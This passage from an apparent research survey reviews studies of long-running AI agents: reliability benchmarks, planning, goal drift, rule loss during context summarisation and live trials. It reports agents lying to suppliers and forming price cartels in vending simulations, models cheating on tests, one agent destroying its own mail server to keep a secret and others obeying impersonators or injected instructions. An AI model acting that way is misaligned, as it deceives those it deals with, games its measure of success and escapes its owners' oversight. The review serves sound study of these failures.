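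Robustness is the agent's accuracy under a disturbance divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. The researchers reworded each instruction in five ways without changing its meaning. In other runs, they made tools fail with 20% probability, or changed details such as the names of data fields and the format of dates.

Each agent stated its confidence after finishing a task, and its predictability score is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A high score requires both good calibration (tasks given 80% confidence succeed 80% of the time) and good discrimination (the agent is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong). An agent that states 70% confidence on every task and succeeds 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help in choosing which cases to send to a person.

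The safety score depends on how often an agent breaks rules and how much harm the breaches could do. On τ-bench, these rules included checking a customer's identity and charging the right amount. A language model read the record of each run and rated the severity of any breach as low, medium or high. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the overall reliability score because an average could hide catastrophic harm by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time.

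Reliability improved slightly overall, mostly on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The newest models broke fewer rules, but the most common breach was still a wrong charge or refund. Better calibration did not always bring better discrimination. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the latest models did worse than earlier ones.

Consistency stayed low in every model. The agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, and their costs varied widely. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Most models coped well when tools failed, but many did worse when the researchers merely reworded the request. The latest models handled rewording somewhat better. In a benefits office, two claimants with the same circumstances could get different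 decisions because they worded their claims differently.

Rabanser and colleagues note several limits. The two benchmarks cover few of the tasks agents meet in practice, and each agent ran on only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. The language model that judged safety may make mistakes. The choice of measures is partly subjective, and setting randomness to zero may make agents look more reliable than in normal use. Benchmark errors also distort the results. On the full set of 50 airline tasks, agents seemed more overconfident, partly because the faulty answer key marked some correct work as wrong. The 26 remaining tasks give only 130 runs per model under normal conditions, too few to reliably measure failure rates below one in a hundred.

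Larger models were generally better calibrated, more robust and safer, which partly supports the view that more capable models are more reliable. Consistency did not increase with model size, but very high accuracy guarantees it, since an agent with an average success rate of 99.9% must have an outcome consistency of at least 0.996. Measuring consistency would therefore add little on a narrow job with that success rate, and the operator would need to know what happens in the 0.1% of cases where the agent fails.

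### Language models and classical planners

Planning means choosing a sequence of actions before taking the first one. A water company that wants to drain a reservoir for repairs has to order the steps so that no district loses its supply. Computer scientists have long written programs called classical planners for such problems. A person describes the starting state, the goal, and what each action requires and changes. The planner then searches for a sequence that reaches the goal, and a separate program can check the plan step by step.

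Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University tested language models on problems of this kind. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues found that GPT-4, the best model they tested, produced a valid plan about 12% of the time on average. In one set of problems, Blocksworld, a hand rearranges stacks of blocks. When the researchers replaced the names of the actions with unrelated words, GPT-4 almost always failed, although the logic was the same. They concluded that the model was relying on familiar text rather than working out a plan.

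OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, did much better. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati reported in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) that it solved 97.8% of the Blocksworld problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones, but only about 24% of longer problems that needed at least 20 steps. It also often produced plans for problems that had no solution, which is dangerous in an agent that should report when a schedule is impossible. The classical planner Fast Downward solved all the standard Blocksworld problems in a fraction of a second each.

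A year later the gap had narrowed considerably. *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp) compared three language models with the classical planner LAMA on problems from an international planning competition. GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA. All three models did worse when the researchers scrambled the names in the problems, which makes no difference to a classical planner, but the drop was smaller than in earlier studies. The early finding that language models cannot plan no longer describes the best of them, and models newer than GPT-5, which dates from August 2025, have probably improved further.

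A classical planner still has an advantage over a language model, because its plans are guaranteed to be correct if the description of the problem is correct. Kambhampati's group has proposed getting the same guarantee from a language model by having a separate program check its plans and reject faulty ones. But if the description omits a stuck valve, a planner can produce a plan that fails, and a checker can approve one. These benchmarks also assume that every action has its expected effect, so they do not test whether a model can detect that a pump has failed to start and change its plan.

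### Whole jobs

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests whether AI agents can do complete paid projects. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had already finished, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project had taken the freelancer about 11 hours. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would find its work at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of the projects. Many submissions were incomplete or included files that would not open.

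In November 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The best score had risen sixteenfold in thirteen months, but a client would still reject more than half of the leading agent's work. Clients can inspect and refuse each finished project, a safeguard that few infrastructure decisions have.

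The research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Measured against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which suggests that a model reviewing its own decisions may approve mistakes. The tasks come from Epoch, a small research organisation, so Hong's results may not carry over to other work, but they agree with METR's finding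 that models are weaker where success depends on judgment.

### Continuous duty, rare events and irreversible acts

METR's researchers have listed ways in which their tasks differ from real work, and Witkin's *Against the METR graph* uses the list to argue that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers. A program scores every task, and no task involves other autonomous agents. Few tasks require careful use of a limited resource or penalize a single mistake severely, and the environment rarely changes unless the agent acts. Witkin's conclusion goes too far for self-contained software work, where horizons have risen along with other measures of ability. The criticism is stronger for a power grid, where demand changes every minute whatever the controller does, other companies' systems respond to its actions, and one switching error can cut off a town's power.

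None of these benchmarks tests continuous operation. Every run starts fresh and ends when the agent submits its work or reaches a limit. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so success on a task that takes a person 16 hours may involve only a few hours of operation. That success doesn't show how an agent would perform in its tenth week of running a pumping station, when its records are long and the equipment has aged.

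These benchmarks also lack rare events. Rabanser and colleagues made tools fail with a probability of 20%, which is a sensible way to collect enough failures to study but does not reproduce the combinations of faults that test a real plant hardest. Running each of METR's 228 tasks six times gives 1,368 attempts, far too few to confirm the error rate of one in 10 million that the five-minute controller needed.

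Errors in these tests do no lasting harm, because an agent that deletes a database or refunds the wrong customer does so in a simulation that researchers can reset. Success rates therefore count harmless and disastrous failures equally. The severity ratings in Rabanser and colleagues' study partly correct for this, but they are a language model's estimates of hypothetical damage. Models may also detect that they are being tested and behave more carefully than they would in service.

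A benchmark needs agreed right answers to score against, and public decisions often have none. Making the test longer or harsher would not solve this. Lee points out that the goals of real work can also change while people are doing it.

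## Laboratory studies of why agents get worse during long runs

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, cites evidence that an agent's chance of error varies during a run. Failures cluster at particular stages, and the logs of coding agents contain measurable warning signs before a failure. Long runs may therefore be riskier for reasons other than having more steps. Researchers have looked for these reasons in controlled experiments, most of which manipulate the context, meaning the instructions, earlier steps and tool results that a model receives each time it acts.

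### Past errors raise the error rate

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a task that needs no planning. Each model received a dictionary that assigned a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of 100 common words. At each turn, it had to look up the number for a given word and add it to a running total, without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest models did the first step almost perfectly, but even the best, a version of Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. The models were nearly perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers, but they had trouble keeping track of the total.

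Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on, even though the researchers marked each addition separately and did not penalise a model for starting from a wrong total. Either the length of the record or the mistakes in it could have caused this decline. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with answers containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect when the record had no errors. Their accuracy fell as the share of planted errors rose, and larger models were no more resistant than smaller ones. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. A likely reason is that models learn in training to continue a text in the same way, and a text full of mistakes usually continues with more of them.

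Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two explanations: reinforcement learning rewards these models for right answers rather than plausible continuations, and the software removes their earlier reasoning from the record, so they think about each turn afresh. Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step did not remove the effect. Most leading agents now reason before they act, so they are probably less prone to it, though Qwen3 models were the only reasoning models tested with planted errors.

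Reasoning also let models complete longer chains of additions in one answer. GPT-5 added up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, while the next best model, Claude Sonnet 4, managed 432. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would imply about one error in 10,000 steps, the same rate as the five-minute controller that went wrong ten times a year.

For models that do not reason first, showing only the most recent turns reduced the problem. This works for a running total because the next step depends only on those turns. Telling the models to recheck the whole history worked less well. Gemma 3 models improved at first but then ran out of context space, and the reasoning Qwen3 models made arithmetic mistakes while checking. Li and colleagues likewise point out that a model asked to reconsider may replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Having an ordinary program keep the total would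 be more dependable for this task.

The experiment covers many short turns rather than many hours. To get evidence from more realistic work, Sinha and colleagues read annotated logs of failed runs on three agent benchmarks. They judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% on household tasks described in text. These estimates are rough because it is often debatable whether a single step was a mistake.

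### Longer reasoning makes failures less consistent

An agent that fails repeatedly may make the same mistake each time or a different one. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by asking models each question at least 30 times and splitting the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer lies from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their average. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, and it runs from 0 (always the same mistake) to 1 (no consistent mistake).

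If an agent's code passes a software test in a fraction q of attempts, the error is 1 − q, the squared bias is (1 − q)² and the variance is q(1 − q), so the incoherence is q. Across a set of tests, incoherence is the chance that a fresh attempt would pass a test the agent has just failed.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Models were more incoherent on the questions where they reasoned longer or took more actions. Hard questions take longer, so the researchers also compared answers to the same question. The longer half of the answers was considerably more incoherent than the shorter half, although both halves were about equally accurate. The difficulty of the question therefore can't fully explain the result, but this doesn't prove that length causes incoherence, since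 a model that has become incoherent may also take longer to finish.

Within the Qwen3 family, larger models were more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions they were at least as inconsistent as smaller models, though this trend was noisy. More capable models therefore make fewer errors, but their errors are not necessarily more predictable. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier.

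In a test that averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, but bias did not change. Larger reasoning budgets helped slightly in most models. An agent that controls a plant can compare several proposed actions before it chooses one, but it cannot average the results of repeated attempts at an action such as opening a valve. Hägele and colleagues make the same point about actions in general, which can rarely be undone and tried again.

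Hägele and colleagues expect failures of advanced AI to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. METR found that most sets of repeated runs on one task ended the same way every time, which is a reason for caution. The two findings are compatible because Hägele and colleagues show that failures become more random as runs get longer, not that most failures are random. Their evidence comes from single questions and coding tasks, and does not cover days of operation or tasks with unclear goals.

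### Goals drift under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The instructions set one goal, either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent received news stories and emails from clients and staff that contained arguments for the other goal but no orders to change. The drift score is the drop in the share of available money that the agent put into stocks suited to its goal, compared with a run without pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2.

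When the instructions only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to cut emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for those told to seek profit. Telling agents to pursue only their assigned goal nearly eliminated the drift. This instruction was less effective in a second test, where agents had to seek profit for a time to serve their main goal of cutting emissions, then switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of profit-seeking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted only slightly after 64 quarters, a run of more than 90,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). Agents drifted more by failing to sell stocks that conflicted with their goal than by buying them.

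Distance from the original instructions does not seem to be the main cause of drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with meaningless text of the same length, most agents drifted much less. When they replaced only the agent's own messages with random strings, drift grew with the number of those messages, which suggests that agents copy the pattern of their past behaviour, as in self-conditioning. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

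Newer models drift less in the original test. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found practically no drift over 30 quarters in GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. They then had each model take over a fund from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini continued in the wrong direction. Reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude seemed to recognise the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only the two GPT-5 models returned to it consistently. An operator who replaces an agent with a better one partway through a job may therefore pass on the old agent's drift along with its records.

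Menon and colleagues also changed the agents' goal from seeking profit to minimising emissions after 15 quarters. Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal, while the reasoning version of Claude usually adopted it. A government department could have the same problem if it changed the rules of a benefit while an agent was processing claims.

Menon and colleagues also built a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Messages from administrators and the deaths of critically ill patients pushed it to treat the sickest first. Most of the newer models kept to the insurance rule, and they recovered from inherited drift better than in the trading simulation. Menon and colleagues count this as success because the drift score measures how well an agent keeps to its assigned goal, not whether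 the goal is good. Many people would prefer an agent that questioned the rule.

Coding agents drifted faster in a study with more realistic work. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave agents 12 programming requests in a row and a standing rule to follow. One rule told them to save time by relying on stored login data instead of rechecking each user's authorisation. Comments in the code argued that this was insecure. GPT-5 mini obeyed the rule at first but broke it in every run by the ninth request. Claude Haiku 4.5 never broke it in this test, and Grok Code Fast 1 broke it in only one run of ten. Agents broke rules that favoured security much less often, which suggests that they drift more readily towards values acquired in training.

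The comments manipulate the agent through its input text, and the agent met more of them as it went on, so the study does not show how much it would have drifted with time alone. When there were no comments, Saebo and colleagues found that violations rose mainly for a rule about storing passwords in code, and these violations looked more like oversights than deliberate choices.

### Contexts, summaries and memory files lose instructions

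An agent may break a rule because its context has filled with other text. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested 12 models on a scripted software fault that took up to 25 turns to investigate. At the second turn, the agent read a file listing three things every answer had to include and five it had to avoid. In some trials, Gamage also added descriptions of 20 unneeded tools, about 10,000 tokens of text.

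In Gamage's tests, Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5 but only 33% at turn 16, while it included the required incident number every time. Of the four models with separate results for each rule, three followed this pattern and one, Gemma 4 31B, kept nearly all the rules throughout. Failures rose with the amount of text in the context but hardly at all with the number of turns. Repeating the rules periodically restored compliance. The rules covered only formatting, so Gamage leaves open whether compliance with a ban on revealing passwords would decline at the same rate. If it did, a monitor that checked only for required items would miss the violations.

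Even a large context eventually fills up during a long run. The software that runs the agent then replaces older text with a summary, a step called compaction. In *Governance Decay* (2026), Shiyang Chen tested what happens to rules during compaction. In a typical scenario, the agent learns that it must never email anyone outside the company, does some unrelated work, and then receives a request to email an outside lawyer. Chen ran seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, through nine such scenarios.

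No model broke the rule while it was still in the context. After the context was summarised once, models broke it in 30% of cases, with rates from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5. Other models checked 81 of the summaries and found that 63 omitted the rule. Agents broke the rule in 40% of those 63 cases and in none of the 18 where the summary kept it. Models were most likely to break rules specific to one organisation after a summary, because training already makes them reluctant to delete a production database or reveal private data.

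Violations depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which model acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke 7% of organisation-specific rules when it worked from its own summaries but 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. Chen deliberately kept the summaries short, and violations fell as the word limit rose, from 28% at 15 words to 7% at 300. Violations also increased with repeated summarising, reaching 78% after four rounds in a separate test. An agent running for a month might summarise its record many more times than that.

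Copying the rule back into the context after each summary reduced violations to zero and used about 47 tokens. Agents still completed 99% of permitted actions, so the copied rule did not make them overcautious. Placing the rule in the fixed instructions that the software never summarises worked equally well. A mail server that rejects outside addresses would be safer still, because it would work whatever the agent's context contained.

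*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) found a similar loss in records of real coding sessions, where summaries kept at most 28.6% of the side conditions that users had set. In controlled tests, a separate program that extracted such conditions before each summary kept more than 90% of them. By contrast, *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that two models with million-token contexts did about equally well on long tasks whether the software summarised at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. The paper notes that real sessions contain many user instructions that exist nowhere else. A summary can therefore preserve the main task, which benchmarks score, but lose a condition that a user mentioned once.

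Summaries can also introduce mistakes. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) examined the instructions that 29 widely used agent systems give for writing summaries, and found that most ask for decisions and next steps as well as facts. Much of the reasoning in the resulting summaries had no basis in what the agent had observed, and most failed runs followed a particular entry in a summary. Why summaries cause agents to make mistakes is harder to establish. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) compared the next actions an agent took when working from a summary with those it took when working from the full record, but could not fully separate the effects of missing information, distorted progress reports and failure to use what the summary contained.

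Some agents save notes in memory files outside the context, but these files have faults too. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study in which software that merged such notes kept a claim but dropped the source's limits on how the claim could be used. This happened in 48 of 49 combinations of model and memory system. The paper also describes a study in which facts changed over time. A memory that only added new entries did worse than no memory at all, while deleting contradicted entries kept the agent accurate. A maintenance agent would likewise need to delete a note that a valve was closed if an engineer later opened it.

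Resetting an agent's context by removing old turns protects it from its past mistakes, but may also remove a rule that appears nowhere else. Chen found that discarding the oldest text caused even more violations than summarising it. A safer design would keep rules, current readings and unfinished work in separate files, and rebuild the context from them at each reset.

### Gaming the measure of success and reporting false progress

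An agent can also meet its target without doing the work. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in METR's tests more than earlier models had, which suggests that newer models are not reliably better. Hägele and colleagues attribute part of an agent's bias to a mismatch between what its training rewards and what its designers wanted. They believe their own tasks contained little such mismatch, but they worry that where it exists, it will come to cause most of the remaining errors, because a more capable agent pursues the rewarded target more accurately. For example, a pumping agent that learned to keep the alarm count low could succeed by raising the alarm thresholds.

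An agent could cheat on the first day of a run by changing the thresholds, but a long run gives it more opportunities and, if nobody is watching, more time before anyone finds out. METR's comparison between models does not show whether an agent becomes more likely to cheat as a run goes on.

An agent can falsely report finished work without cheating. In some of the logs that Sinha and colleagues read, an agent misjudged its progress because it relied on its own earlier statements. Compaction may contribute if a summary records a planned repair as completed and the agent never checks the equipment again. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* proposes a partial solution in which a second model compares each entry in a summary with the results the agent's tools returned, and the software removes entries based only on plans or interpretations.

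That check depends on accurate tool results. Li and colleagues note that adding more monitors that read the same record does not help. However, a flow meter that the agent can read but not alter could confirm a repair.

### How often these mechanisms cause failures in operation

The experiments measure how likely an agent is to fail once a particular trigger is present, such as a lost rule or a record full of mistakes. The number of failures in operation also depends on how often the trigger occurs and how often something corrects the agent in time. Chen's 30% violation rate applies to a request for a forbidden action that arrives after a summary. If nothing stopped the agent, the operator could expect about 16 violations a year if such a request arrived once a week, but only 0.03 a year if it arrived once in ten years. The experiment does not show which figure is more realistic for a benefits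 office or a water company.

Researchers made the triggers common to study them. They filled records with errors, kept up the pressure for a whole run and set tight limits on summaries, all of which may exaggerate the danger. On the other hand, the controlled tests lasted for a few dozen to a hundred turns, or a handful of summaries, and none ran an agent for weeks. They also mostly studied one mechanism at a time. In a real plant, a lost instruction might lead to an error that the agent repeats, and a false progress report might hide both.

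Sinha and colleagues, who read the logs of failed runs, came closest to showing how much one mechanism contributes, but they report shares of benchmark failures, not a rate per hour of operation. To estimate that rate, an operator would need complete logs of successful and failed runs, a count of how often each trigger occurred, and a way to tell which mechanism caused each failure.

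## Trials with AI managing a business, a computer network or a life-support plant

Researchers have also given agents an ongoing job, such as running a shop or a life-support plant, and observed them over days or months of real or simulated time. These trials show whether an agent notices its mistakes and recovers from them while the work goes on, but they rarely isolate the cause of a failure the way a controlled experiment can.

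### A simulated vending machine

Backlund and Petersson (2025), founders of the agent-testing company Andon Labs, put AI agents in charge of a simulated vending machine in *Vending-Bench*. Each agent started with $500 and had to find wholesalers, order stock by email, set prices and pay a fee of $2 a day. A language model wrote the wholesalers' replies, and a formula calculated daily sales from the price, season and weather. The agent could see only the latest 30,000 tokens of its own record but could keep unlimited notes. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row.

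Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average of $2,218 in cash and inventory over five runs. One person who tried the task for five hours finished with $844. But Sonnet's lowest result was $476, less than it started with, and in at least one run it sold nothing. On average, each model stopped selling before its runs ended, with Sonnet stopping after 102 days.

Some breakdowns began with a small mistake. In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent assumed that an order had arrived before it had, and so could not fill the machine. Instead of checking again the next day, it misread the rules, concluded that the business had failed and announced its closure. When the daily $2 charge continued, it tried to contact the FBI. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between such breakdowns and when the record outgrew the agent's context, which suggests that memory limits were not the cause.

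Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version that lasts a simulated year and is scored only on the final bank balance. Suppliers may overcharge or go out of business, deliveries may come late, and customers may demand refunds. One run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. A slide from an Andon Labs talk, published by AI Engineer (2026), gives the length as about 2,000 turns, compared with 175 or fewer for the other benchmarks it lists.

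In September, Andon Labs added several models in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported newer scores in November in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). Each figure below is an average over several runs.

| Model | Balance after one simulated year | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | Google |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | OpenAI |
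| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Anthropic |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | xAI |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Anthropic |
| Grok 4.3 | $35 | xAI |

The leading models no longer break down partway through the year. Andon Labs reports that they tend to use their tools at a steady rate throughout and show no sign of getting worse. The spread between runs has also narrowed, to ±$1,074 for GPT-6 Astra (7% of its average) and ±$2,094 for Claude Opus 5 (19%). But five runs are too few to rule out an occasional disaster. If an agent ruined the business in one year out of 20, a set of five runs would include no such failure 77% of the time.

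Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, nearly four times the best model's balance. Nobody has shown that a person would earn this much in practice.

Newer models do not always earn more. Claude Opus 5.5 made less than Opus 5, and Claude Fable 5.2, which leads the other models on whole freelance projects, came twelfth. According to 新智元, Fable 5.2 recognised the test and recalled details from the paper that introduced it. It treated supplier closures and customer complaints as possible traps set by the testers. It placed only small orders, bargained weakly and overpaid for goods by 40%. Andon Labs attributes only part of the poor score to this caution, because the model also had trouble keeping track of events.

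Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. Fable 5.2's suspicions were partly right, because the designers had written dishonest suppliers and sudden closures into the simulation. But these suspicions make its score hard to interpret. The model might trade more boldly when running a real business, or it might mistake a real bankruptcy for part of a test.

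### Profit by dishonest means

Vending-Bench 2 tells the agent that its bank balance is the only measure of success, and several models have raised the balance in ways that a business owner might forbid. Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 all lied to suppliers. To exclude honest errors, Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or the model's reasoning showed that it had made the figure up.

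In one run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those lower amounts. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for. Grok 4.7 refused most refunds and recorded in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. A note like that matters more in a long run than a single lie, because the agent may keep following it for months.

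Andon Labs also runs a version in which several agents trade at the same location and can email each other. Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games in this version. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) reports a game in which GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon undercut it.

A model can succeed without such behaviour, since GPT-6 Astra earned more than any of the three models tested in September and never lied. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times, so a newer model can improve in one kind of conduct and remain dishonest in another. Anyone who had an agent run a bus network with a single financial target would have to check both whether and how it met the target.

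### Shops with real customers

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an early trial with real customers, who bargain, joke and ask for favours, whereas simulated customers respond to prices according to a formula. For about a month, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small automated shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with help from Andon Labs. Anthropic thought the agent had come close to success but failed in odd ways.

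Andon Labs was harsher about its own agents in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), calling them clearly unready to manage a business by themselves. None had made a meaningful profit, even though staff intervened regularly. The agents used their tools well and handled small tasks, but they planned poorly and often put pleasing the customer ahead of making money. One sold customers credit towards its happy-hour prices, which amounted to borrowing from them on terrible terms.

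In December 2025, Anthropic and the *Wall Street Journal* gave two AI agents $1,000 to start a business in the newspaper's offices. One ran a vending kiosk and the other acted as its chief executive. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the business ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and lost its money. The supervising agent evidently did not stop the bad purchases.

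Andon Labs has since expanded its trials to a shop and a café, according to interview notes from the podcast Latent Space. An AI called Luna runs the shop, which has a three-year lease and human employees. The café, in Sweden, stocks fresh food that spoils, a problem that a vending machine largely avoids. An agent that orders too many tomatoes cannot save them to sell later, and it has to rely on someone in the building to tell it that they have rotted.

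The most recent results come from online businesses. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AIs invent businesses and compete to make the most profit in the real world. On 5 December 2026, all 15 businesses listed had lost money, between $18 and $503 each. Together they had made 12 sales, and 10 of them had made none. New businesses often lose money at first, and inventing one is harder than keeping an established one going, so these losses do not show that the same models would fail at running an established shop. Still, the results are far worse than those in the simulation, where customers who want a cold drink already exist and the agent only has to buy and price the drinks sensibly to make a profit.

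### Agents on live computer systems

In 2025, IBM released ITBench, a benchmark for computer operations. In its outage scenarios, the researchers introduce a fault into a running set of cloud services, and the agent has to find the cause and restore the service. The agents IBM tested at the release resolved fewer than one in seven of these scenarios, even though computer operations would seem to suit agents better than shopkeeping, because the agent can inspect and repair everything through text. The models in those agents are now far out of date.

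Fault-repair tests of this kind begin with an alarm, so the agent knows that something is wrong. An agent on continuous duty would spend most of its time on systems that are working, where an unnecessary repair can cause an outage. Success in these tests is therefore weak evidence of how often an agent would make unnecessary repairs.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, 2026) reports a two-week trial in which AI agents looked after computer accounts. The six agents, four using Kimi K2.5 and two using Claude Opus 4.6, each had email, persistent file storage and an unrestricted command line. They could start tasks on a schedule without asking anyone. Twenty researchers talked to them on a live chat server. Some made ordinary requests, while others impersonated the agents' owners or tried to talk the agents into harmful actions.

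The researchers recorded ten kinds of vulnerability and six cases of safe behaviour. In one of the worst incidents, someone other than the owner asked an agent to keep a secret from its owner, and the agent destroyed its own mail server to do so. Another agent refused to "share" emails containing bank and medical details but sent them when a researcher asked it to "forward" them. In a chat channel where it had no earlier history, an agent accepted someone as its owner because they had copied the owner's display name. It then overwrote its own files and handed over administrative access.

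Other failures built up quietly. The agents started background processes with no condition for stopping them. One agent's mail server ran out of space after researchers repeatedly sent large attachments, and nobody received a warning. A researcher told two agents to relay each other's messages, and they kept going for about an hour before ending the loop themselves.

The same agents also resisted some attacks. The one that destroyed its mail server rejected at least 14 versions of a hidden instruction, including some in images and encoded text. But when a user added harmful instructions to a document the agent had helped write, the agent tried to follow them. It also gave in, after more than 12 refusals, to a researcher who kept blaming it for an earlier breach of privacy. An agent's refusal is therefore weak evidence that it will still refuse days later if the same person keeps asking.

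Sixteen selected incidents cannot establish a failure rate, especially since many of the researchers were looking for weaknesses. Shapira distinguishes failures that a model might avoid if it understood its social setting better from failures built into the system's design. An agent that trusts a document at an address someone else controls is an example of a design failure, and a more capable model would not by itself fix this.

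### Contests to run a power grid

RTE, the company that runs France's high-voltage grid, has held contests called Learning to Run a Power Network since 2019. Entrants submit programs, most of them trained with machine learning, that operate a simulated grid in five-minute steps. A program can switch lines on or off, rearrange the connections inside substations and change the output of power stations. The run ends if overloaded lines bring down the grid.

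The 2020 contest at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, tested the programs on simulated weeks of operation. In one track an opponent disconnected lines without warning, and in the other the share of renewable power varied. A team from the Chinese company Baidu won both, but even the winning program did not keep the grid running through every test week. Successful programs generally left the grid alone while all lines were safely below their limits. When a line came close to its limit, they tried possible responses on a copy of the simulator before choosing one. Real grid operators also test their actions on a computer model, but their model matches the real grid less exactly than the copy matched the simulator.

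In 2021 the organisers added an imaginary human operator. A program could raise an alarm when it predicted it would lose control, but it had to name the region in trouble. Each alarm used up some of the operator's limited attention, so a program could not avoid penalties by raising alarms constantly. It lost points if it gave no warning of a blackout or gave one too late to be useful.

The contest tested the ability to be less confident when about to fail, which the language models in Rabanser and colleagues' study often lacked. Nobody took over after an alarm, so the contest did not test whether the warning would have saved the grid. In unsupervised operation, the alarm would have to start an automatic response, such as handing control to a simpler program, because nobody would be there to answer it.

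### A simulated lunar habitat

In *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked*, Habdank (2026) tested agents against prompt injection, in which an agent mistakes text in the data it reads for an instruction. The agent ran the life-support equipment of a simulated lunar habitat, based on a NASA simulator, with four people inside. Its instructions were to keep them alive. The simulation covered 120 hours. The plant ran without the agent for the first day, and the agent then worked up to 24 watches, spaced four hours apart. On each watch it could read the state of the air, inspect the equipment and change the settings, and it had to read a communications feed.

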